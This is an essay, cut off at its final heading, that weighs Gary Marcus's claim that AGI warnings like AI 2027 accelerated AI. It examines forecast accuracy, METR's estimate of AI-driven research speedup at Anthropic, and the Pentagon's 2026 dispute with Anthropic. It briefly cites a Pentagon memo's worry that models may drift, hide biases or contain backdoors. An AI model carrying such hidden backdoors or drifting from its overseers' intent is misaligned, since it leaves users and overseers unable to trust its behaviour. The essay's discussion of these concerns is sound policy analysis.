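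AI 2027 borrowed from Aschenbrenner. Its mention of Chinese spies inside OpenBrain links to his chapter on locking down the laboratories. An official who read both works could conclude that they made the same argument. If so, the safety advocates share some responsibility for the confusion, since they chose to tell their story as a race with China. But an official who wanted permission to race didn't need to infer it from AI 2027, because Aschenbrenner had already recommended racing.

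The companies had the most direct route to the drafters. In March 2025, Anthropic sent its recommendations for the Action Plan to the White House science office, where Ball later wrote the plan. It told officials to expect "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027 that would match or exceed the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Anthropic seems to be the only AI company with an official timeline. Anthropic's date was earlier than Kokotajlo's own median, and the White House received it first.

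Some officials had reached the same conclusion without AI 2027. In March 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, Biden's former adviser on AI, under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming".

Vance's remark to Douthat is a clear case of a senior official citing a safety advocate, and no evidence as clear connects Vance or the Action Plan to Aschenbrenner. But citations probably understate the companies' influence. Altman could appear beside the president, so he didn't need Vance to mention an essay of his. Anthropic is also hard to place in only one of the three groups, since it came out of the safety movement and now sells the technology.

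### Urgency without the danger

The AI Now Institute, which has studied how talk of AGI and AI races affects policy, argues that such talk makes AI seem inevitable, on the reasoning that if one company or country doesn't build AGI, another will. This gives governments an excuse not to regulate the systems people already use, since the race appears to continue whatever they do. It also reduces the debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down, leaving little room to ask what AI is for. The institute thinks that, as a result, both the Biden and Trump administrations acted as the industry's "chief enabler".

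This interpretation of speeches, policies and company statements doesn't measure how much the language changed any decision. But it suggests how a warning could help speed up AI even when nobody in government accepts it as a warning. A guest on *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about US-China relations, made a similar charge against AI 2027 and "Situational Awareness". He said that they "hyperstition the race", meaning that they help make it real by getting people to believe in it. The episode's notes recommend an analysis of a speech by Xi Jinping, which explains that such a speech gives everyone below him "something to cite". A vivid scenario could do much the same for an official in Washington who already wanted more data centers.

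The best reply to the evidence from the Action Plan is therefore that officials may have accepted the urgency of the warnings while dismissing the danger. They could reject the idea of AI killing everyone and still remember the prediction that something enormous would happen in 2027. Landau-Taylor had predicted roughly this response two months before AI 2027 appeared. That response would explain why an administration that despised doomers sometimes sounded like them, and why the plan has much more about winning than about losing control.

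This reply would be hard to prove wrong. On its logic, an official who repeats the warning shows that it worked as publicity, and one who rejects it has absorbed the urgency without noticing. Testing the reply would require finding something officials did that made sense only if AGI was very near. The H20 decision points the other way, and most of the Action Plan would make sense if AI were just a valuable industry. Urgency might still have made officials move faster on things they already wanted to do. If so, the scenario deserves a small share of the credit or blame, along with Altman, Amodei, Aschenbrenner and the Chinese companies that had shown how close behind they were.

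The scenario also had effects outside the White House. Lifland told AXRP that the title had led many readers to focus on the date more than the team expected, and that some fixated on 2027 itself, which supports Marcus's view that the timeline was what spread. He also said that people were now entering AI safety work because of the scenario, with a clearer idea of what they were trying to prevent. Their work could slow AI down or make it safer, but it will take longer to show results than issuing building permits.

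In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a sequel that did make recommendations. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the sequel called for an international deal, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Verification is meant to address the problem Vance had raised in Rome, since each country could check that the other had slowed down too.

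## How forecasts of imminent AGI have fared

Marcus starts from the premise that forecasts of AGI within two or three years were very wrong. Most such forecasts are too vague to check, but AI 2027 gives figures for what AI would do and earn at each stage from 2025 to 2027. Its authors have scored their own predictions and recorded how their views changed. Self-scoring calls for some caution, though they put the predictions and results in a public spreadsheet.

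When Marcus published his essay in March 2026, events were well behind the scenario, and its authors had spent much of the previous year moving their predicted dates later. By November they had moved them earlier again, to about the original dates or even before.

### Scoring AI 2027

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. A pace of 50 percent would mean that events were taking twice as long as predicted.

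OpenAI's valuation shows how this works. It stood at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading AI company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months later. OpenAI actually got there in October, after six months. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

*pace = months in the scenario ÷ months in reality = 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 33 percent*

OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion AI 2027 had predicted. AI 2027 also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real faults in open-source software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. The 65 percent combines several categories of prediction like these. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought most of the predictions without numbers were on pace, such as that programming agents would catch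 on while AI personal assistants struggled to find users.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. In a survey about 2025, they expected a SWE-bench score of 88 percent by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81 percent. They underestimated the leading companies' revenue, however, by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. This helps Marcus, because a year when benchmark forecasts were too high reflects worse on the people who expected human-level AI sooner.

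AI 2027 has AI go from doing all the programming to superintelligence over the course of 2027, starting 21 months after the scenario was published. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months would become about 32, so the process would start at the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then delayed both dates by another six to twelve months because they expected the companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

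By July 2026 they had more data and put the pace at about 75 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on what is counted and how it is averaged. Some of the improvement may come from their having dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench one, which had gone badly.

The scenario's political forecasts were less accurate. In the scenario, China's government had merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority by mid-2026, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that this doesn't seem to have happened. This Chinese race effort, the part a hawkish reader would have found most alarming, is among the least accurate forecasts. The biggest error was overestimating how important an issue AI would become to Americans, at least in the survey the authors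 had chosen as a measure.

"Far off the mark" is too harsh for a forecast that had events moving perhaps a quarter too fast. But the score mostly covers predictions that models would improve and companies would make money. The scenario doesn't have AI taking over AI research and soon surpassing people until 2027, and it could be completely wrong about that even if the earlier predictions were right.

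### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones, which are easy to confuse:

- An *Automated Coder* is AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers who had no AI.
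- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI, and the bar is about as high as the one Marcus sets.

The table gives medians, meaning the date by which the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the milestone will have arrived.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
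|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

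In the nine months after AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo delayed his forecast date for AGI by almost three years and Lifland delayed his by about four. Marcus celebrated this retreat in November 2025. A month later, the AI Futures Project published a new model, which put the full automation of programming three to five years later than its old one had. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributed much of the difference to a changed assumption that AI would speed up AI research less before it could do all the programming.

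Newspapers reported that forecasters who had predicted AGI in 2027 had changed their minds. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident AGI would arrive that year. In April 2025, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median was 2028 because he also gave considerable weight to much later years. Several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with the new median, which made the change look bigger than it was.

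The complaint is fair, but the group chose to put a year in the title and should have expected readers to remember it. According to Astral Codex Ten at the launch, the team had kept the story centered on 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change".

Kokotajlo and Lifland both brought their AGI forecasts forward by decades as AI improved, then pushed them back by a few years in 2025. Kokotajlo's median forecast was about 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020 and about 2030 by the end of that year. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

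AI Futures Project started bringing its forecasts forward again in April 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited as the main reason measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, which it calls the model's time horizon. The horizon had originally doubled about every seven months. For recent models, according to *METR Time Horizons*, it was doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because of how impressed he was by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rather than because of a measurement.

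Forecasters who tried to be careful also underestimated AI progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, up from a previous best of about five. In early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised the December forecast to more than 100 hours. By then the measurements were becoming less reliable because METR had few tasks that long, and its margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

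In August the group added a method that relies less on time horizons. It starts from "uplift", the number of times faster that programmers work with AI. The simple version of the method assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was already 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

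*doublings needed = log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months*

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The starting figure is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4. Starting from 1.2 gives a date in spring 2029, and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027. That difference moves the date by only about a year and a half, but all of these dates assume that the doubling continues.

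Kokotajlo's overall median was earlier than the simple method suggests, because the full model accounts for AI speeding up its own improvement. He put an 80 percent chance on a date between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range from the same evidence was June 2027 to October 2070.

### METR's estimate of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published the result of an unusual investigation inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

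METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that extra computing power didn't explain the faster progress, and guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80 percent of the current speedup.

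This is better evidence than a company's boasts, but it has several weaknesses. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear right answers.

Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of that evidence could be read in several ways. Anthropic explained that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently thought that technical details would help rivals, but it was willing to let METR publish the alarming conclusion. That fits poorly with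 the idea that the alarm itself speeds up AI, though Anthropic was thinking about researchers rather than investors.

Five days later the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts. If AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup, it alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI 2027 doesn't reach that level until five months later. In August the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive. They had pushed their dates back in December 2025 because they assumed AI would do little to speed up research before it could do all the programming, and that assumption now looked wrong.

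All six forecasters on the post now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that could do all white-collar work before 2028. To get there, they tried several methods:

- A straight-line projection of recent progress gave July or September 2027.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already does gave late 2027.
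- The speedups that employees report gave mid-2028.
- The group's own model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

Most of these methods start from information about the same company, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. The forecasters also said they wrote the post in a hurry and might have made modeling errors.

A doubling of progress may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies something much bigger. A model's ability depends on how much computing goes into training it and on how efficiently the software uses that computing. AI was speeding up only the software side, so for overall progress to double, software had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving software in turn takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

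*pace of software progress = √(computing for experiments × research work)*

With no extra computing for experiments, doubling the pace of research takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimated that the multiple needed today is around ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. Cotra's estimate comes from a very simple model and could be well off, and employees probably overrate how much AI helps them. But if the staff's figure is even half right, each researcher gets through about a week's work in a day.

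Some people with similar worries had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Marcus accuses such people of overselling AI. Several of them expected too much in 2025, but Greenblatt, Cotra and the AI 2027 team all expected too little in 2026.

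The boldest explicit forecast, Anthropic's prediction of Nobel-level AI by early 2027, may well fail. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, expected it to have clearly proved wrong by mid-2027. If Greenblatt is right, Marcus will have a good example of hype, though it came from an AI company rather than from outsiders.

### Marcus's list of weaknesses

Marcus's main argument against short timelines was the long list of AI faults in a draft he wrote in summer 2025. He found it unbelievable that anyone would solve all of them within 24 to 36 months. That deadline falls between summer 2027 and summer 2028, so his prediction has not yet failed, but some items on the list have held up much better than others.

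**Arithmetic and counting.** Marcus wrote that LLMs often failed to tell the time, count letters or compare decimals. Claude has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, so difficulty with decimals evidently no longer limits what these models can do in mathematics. People who look for silly mistakes can probably still find some, and a proof is little evidence of whether a model can read a clock face, which is a test of vision.

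Marcus joked that a $55 Atari console could beat a billion-dollar LLM at chess, and complained that LLMs couldn't stick to legal moves. Specialized chess programs are still far stronger than LLMs that play unaided. But an LLM that can use other software can run a chess program, as a person would, so the comparison is now a weaker measure of what the whole system can do.

Hallucination is also on the list. OpenAI's o3, then its newest reasoning model, made things up more often than its predecessors. Marcus soon acknowledged that its successor, GPT-5, did so less. Models still hallucinate, and this is a more serious problem for a lawyer or a soldier than for a mathematician whose proof a computer can check.

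**Reasoning and planning.** Marcus cited a paper in which Apple researchers found that models failed on larger versions of logic puzzles, and the work of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who studies how LLMs fail at planning. He also mentioned trick versions of the river-crossing riddle. These failures were a poor guide to how models would do at practical work. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, though only four reliably. Cotra suggests that AI agents may be able to handle longer projects than these results imply, because people usually break a project of several months into shorter pieces, and agents could do the same.

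**World models and new situations.** Marcus thinks LLMs lack a stable internal picture of how things are, and he traces their trouble with unfamiliar situations to a weakness he identified in 1998. This is the hardest item to check because it concerns what goes on inside a model. A proof that eluded mathematicians for over a century is certainly an unfamiliar situation. But better results don't show that anyone has found the "principled solutions" he asked for, and he could say developers have covered up the weakness with more data and computing.

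Marcus was hard-pressed to find any field in which LLMs truly acted without human help. Of his claims, this one has held up worst. By February 2026, nine months after its release, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year. People still set the goals and check much of the work, but many now hand over whole tasks.

Marcus wrote that he saw no evidence of LLMs competing with human scientists and technologists except in menial work, "like autocomplete for coding". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that, besides the mathematics, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics. These successes are in fields where a researcher can state a problem exactly and recognize a correct answer, which is harder in much of science.

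The best current evidence for Marcus comes from tests of messier work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a test from jobs its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would an employee's. When one of its researchers first tried this in February 2026, AI failed every task. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

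A month later Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of both. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, while Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which supports Marcus's complaint that LLMs are bad at judging how likely they are to be right.

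The two models that failed Epoch's staff standard also top its capabilities index, which is the kind of index METR used for its estimate. Progress on Epoch's index may therefore overstate progress in ordinary jobs. Even on one index, a model's abilities vary by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 points in mathematics but 164 in software, below Fable 5.1's 167.

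A system could fail at Epoch's graphic design tasks and still transform AI research, if that research consists mostly of writing code and running experiments with measurable results. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" because it is superb at some things and poor at others that seem easier. It isn't AGI by Marcus's standard, but the gap between the two descriptions is much narrower than it was when Marcus wrote his list.

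### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has also backed his doubts with money. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage agreed on a bet about whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, after six years there. He expected very fast progress, and he also wanted someone to put brakes on it. The tasks cover three levels of ability:

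- Four are things an ordinary adult might do: follow a new film, understand a new novel, write accurate obituaries of *New York Times* quality, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- Two need a professional: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description.
- The other four would test the most gifted people: write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

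If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it fails, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. At ten-to-one odds, Brundage would need to be about 91 percent sure of winning for the gamble to be worthwhile. Marcus says the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not doubt on his own part. Both have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the bet matters more as a record of who was right than for the money.

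A panel of judges will decide, which may take months. Different systems can do different tasks, but each task should take no more than about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The two later made the mathematics task easier after a mathematician raised concerns about it. AI must now translate all 20 papers, but only ones that build on results already in computer-checked libraries.

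The bet is undecided, with almost thirteen months to go. The translation task looks within reach, since a computer has already checked Claude's proof of a much harder result. The code task probably is too, if the judges aren't too strict about "bug-free". The discovery must be made with little or no human involvement, so the judges would have to decide how much the researcher contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They would also have to decide whether pure mathematics counts as science. Whether a book or screenplay deserves a prize is a matter of taste. If the judges reject both, Brundage needs all eight of the other tasks, so he could lose even if AI changes the world in 2027.

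### True warnings and acceleration

Marcus has not adopted short timelines for AGI. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, he said that AGI was probably eight to fifteen years away. In September 2026, he wrote that it was not yet true that machines were superintelligent, "though presumably true eventually". In October, he warned about present systems. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported that he said AI would cost lives and the White House was wrong to let companies police themselves.

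Marcus and Kokotajlo now disagree about when AGI will arrive by at least several years, and perhaps by more than a decade. Marcus's claim that the warnings sped up AI would still hold if Kokotajlo were right. A true forecast would attract investors at least as surely as a false one, and it would keep attracting them because the first investors would see returns. Investors who paid for AGI because of a false forecast would eventually notice that it hadn't come and stop paying. If the forecasts are true, the warnings may have done more to speed up AI than Marcus thinks.

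Forecasters of imminent AGI can't answer Marcus's argument just by being right. Suppose AGI would have arrived in 2030 if nobody had talked about it, but the talk attracted enough money and talent to bring it forward to 2028. A forecast of 2028 would then be accurate partly because people believed it. The more the warnings sped up AGI, the closer the short timelines come to being correct, so Marcus's conclusion that the warnings sped up AI is in tension with his first premise, that the short timelines are wrong. He can keep both if the warnings sped up only LLMs and LLMs don't lead to AGI, but he would then have to explain why LLMs seem to be speeding up AI research.

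Marcus's charge that forecasters oversold imminent AGI would fail if AGI arrived soon. Some forecasters might still have sounded more certain than they were, but the calmer predictions that Marcus thinks deserved more attention would have been the misleading ones.

If AGI is near, an early warning also becomes more valuable, and could be worth having even if it speeds up AI development. Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in December 2028, and warnings such as AI 2027 bring it forward to June 2028. People who started preparing when the scenario appeared in April 2025 would have 38 months. Without the warnings, they might have waited for something like METR's report of November 2026, and would have had 25 months. The warnings would therefore have given them 13 more months to prepare, despite bringing AGI forward by six. But if ChatGPT would have prompted the same people to start preparing anyway,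 the warnings would only have left them with six months less.

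## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Marcus and Mock think talk of AGI has already changed how the US government behaves, whether or not AGI is near. Their main example is the Pentagon's attempt in February 2026 to make Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of Claude, which they blame on years of talk that AI would decide the future. Both wrote within days of the dispute, when most public information about it came from angry posts and leaks. Two lawsuits have since revealed emails, memos and sworn statements from the people involved.

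### How the military came to depend on Claude

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) describes the company as the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that no other company's model was allowed on those networks until early 2026.

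Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. It couldn't see what the military typed into Claude, or switch off or alter a model once the military had it.

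In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do.

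On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir, a contractor that supplies the military with software, whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a sign that Anthropic might cut them off. Six days after the raid, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract. They had 180 days, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Entered Its Manhattan Project Era*.

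### The ultimatum and the ban

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until the end of the afternoon on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers the armed forces and the second that they can't do without it.

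Amodei refused on 26 February. President Trump acted before the deadline the next day, ordering every federal agency at 3:47 p.m. to stop using Anthropic's technology and giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that his department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". In the same post he announced the supply-chain designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal power to impose such a broad ban.

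Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and main negotiator, emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here". By then the United States had gone to war with Iran, and the military was still using Claude to help identify targets.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that Sam Altman had told his staff that afternoon that a deal was emerging. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Altman publicly promised to uphold the same principles as Anthropic but admitted that "the optics don't look good".

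People soon disputed how similar the terms were. Platformer's *What is OpenAI going to do when the truth comes out?* cites reporting by The Verge that OpenAI had accepted fewer restrictions than were in Anthropic's contract. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned from OpenAI on 7 March. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got".

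The difference matters for Marcus's argument because if OpenAI got nearly the terms Anthropic had asked for, the Pentagon's demand for complete control can't explain its break with Anthropic. If OpenAI gave up more, that demand explains at least part of the break. The Verge's reporting supports the view that OpenAI gave up more, which also fits what the Pentagon had said it wanted all along.

### The court cases

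Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so there are two cases. The older law, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage a national security system through the supplier's products. On 27 August, Lin set aside the designation under that law, along with the bans that Trump and Hegseth had posted. She ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond first.

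By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude from outside. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people can't fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticized it so much in the press. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that the ruling still leaves the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

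The newer law, from 2018, is broader: it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work. Challenges under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints the order.

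The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that its motives were irrelevant. They reasoned that even if Anthropic has no remote switch, it shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using the old one forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a company openly enforcing its contract. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

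Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in late November. Morse thought the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until the court acts.

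### What officials said they wanted

Marcus and Mock are right about the cause only if talk of AGI made officials more eager to control AI than they would otherwise have been. Marcus says only that this may be part of the explanation.

Neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's mentions AGI or superintelligence. The closest lines to Mock's "hinge of history" are Trump's statement that "WE will decide the fate of our Country" and Hegseth's that the president and the people would determine "the destiny of our armed forces". Both men were writing about who gives orders to the military, and they could have written the same about a company that made missiles, though a reader who already agreed with Mock might think these lines echo the warnings.

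Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and called the company's terms of service "defective altruism". He evidently knew of the movement and despised it. He could still have absorbed its belief that AI is all-important, but it would be odd to treat his contempt as evidence that he had.

In the section of his 9 January order that introduced the new contract terms, Hegseth promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". This language suggests that he dismissed limits on AI as a concern of impractical people. It is weaker evidence of how powerful he expected AI to become.

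Michael gave the official reasons for the designation in a memo of 2 March. In the passages quoted in Lin's order, he wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted "an approval role" in operations, became hostile in the press, and questioned how the military had used its software. He later explained the claim about an approval role in a sworn statement, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting that they would have to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say over operations, but an officer could reasonably dislike having to call a software company during an attack.

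In early March, Michael said on the *All-In* podcast that Anthropic's question about the Maduro raid had made him wonder what would happen if the software refused to work during the next raid and left people at risk. He raised this with Hegseth, and described a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realized how much they depended on one supplier. He said "I need redundancy," and his remedy was to sign up OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and to try to add Google, all on the same terms.

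Michael was defending a decision that many people had attacked, so he had reason to make it sound practical, but his account fits what the Pentagon did next. A customer worried about losing a useful product looks for other suppliers. An official who believes that whoever controls AI controls the future might do the same, but might also be reluctant to banish the company whose model his staff knew best.

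The threat to use the Defense Production Act is better evidence for Marcus, because the law is for things the country badly needs. But Claude had become essential to the Pentagon by February for the ordinary reason that it was already running on the classified networks and no replacement was ready. Marcus wrote that governments coveted AI so much that they had "taken it by force". Hegseth threatened to do that, but in the end he expelled Anthropic instead.

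Mock could answer that an impulsive child may well throw away a toy he can't have on his own terms, but then his explanation would fit whatever Hegseth did.

The government's later dealings with Anthropic are more revealing. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was providing to help defenders find weaknesses in their software. Within weeks of the designation, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use the model. Officials seem to have wanted Mythos because of what it could already do.

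Michael's memo did use some ideas from AI safety. He wrote that a model might "drift", hide biases or contain backdoors, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Safety researchers have long worried that nobody can look inside a model and be sure how it will behave. Michael used that worry as a reason to exclude the company most closely associated with it. So the warnings may have given him an argument against Anthropic, even if they didn't make him want Claude.

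Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* gives Marcus some support. It describes the fears in AI 2027 as widely shared among defense intellectuals, including the fear that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent defenseless. Defense intellectuals write reports and advise officials, so the idea could have reached Hegseth's staff without anyone citing it. Neither lawsuit would necessarily have revealed such influence, because the judges had to decide whether the government punished speech or enforced a contract, and had no reason to ask what officials had been reading about AI since 2023.

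### Other explanations for the quarrel

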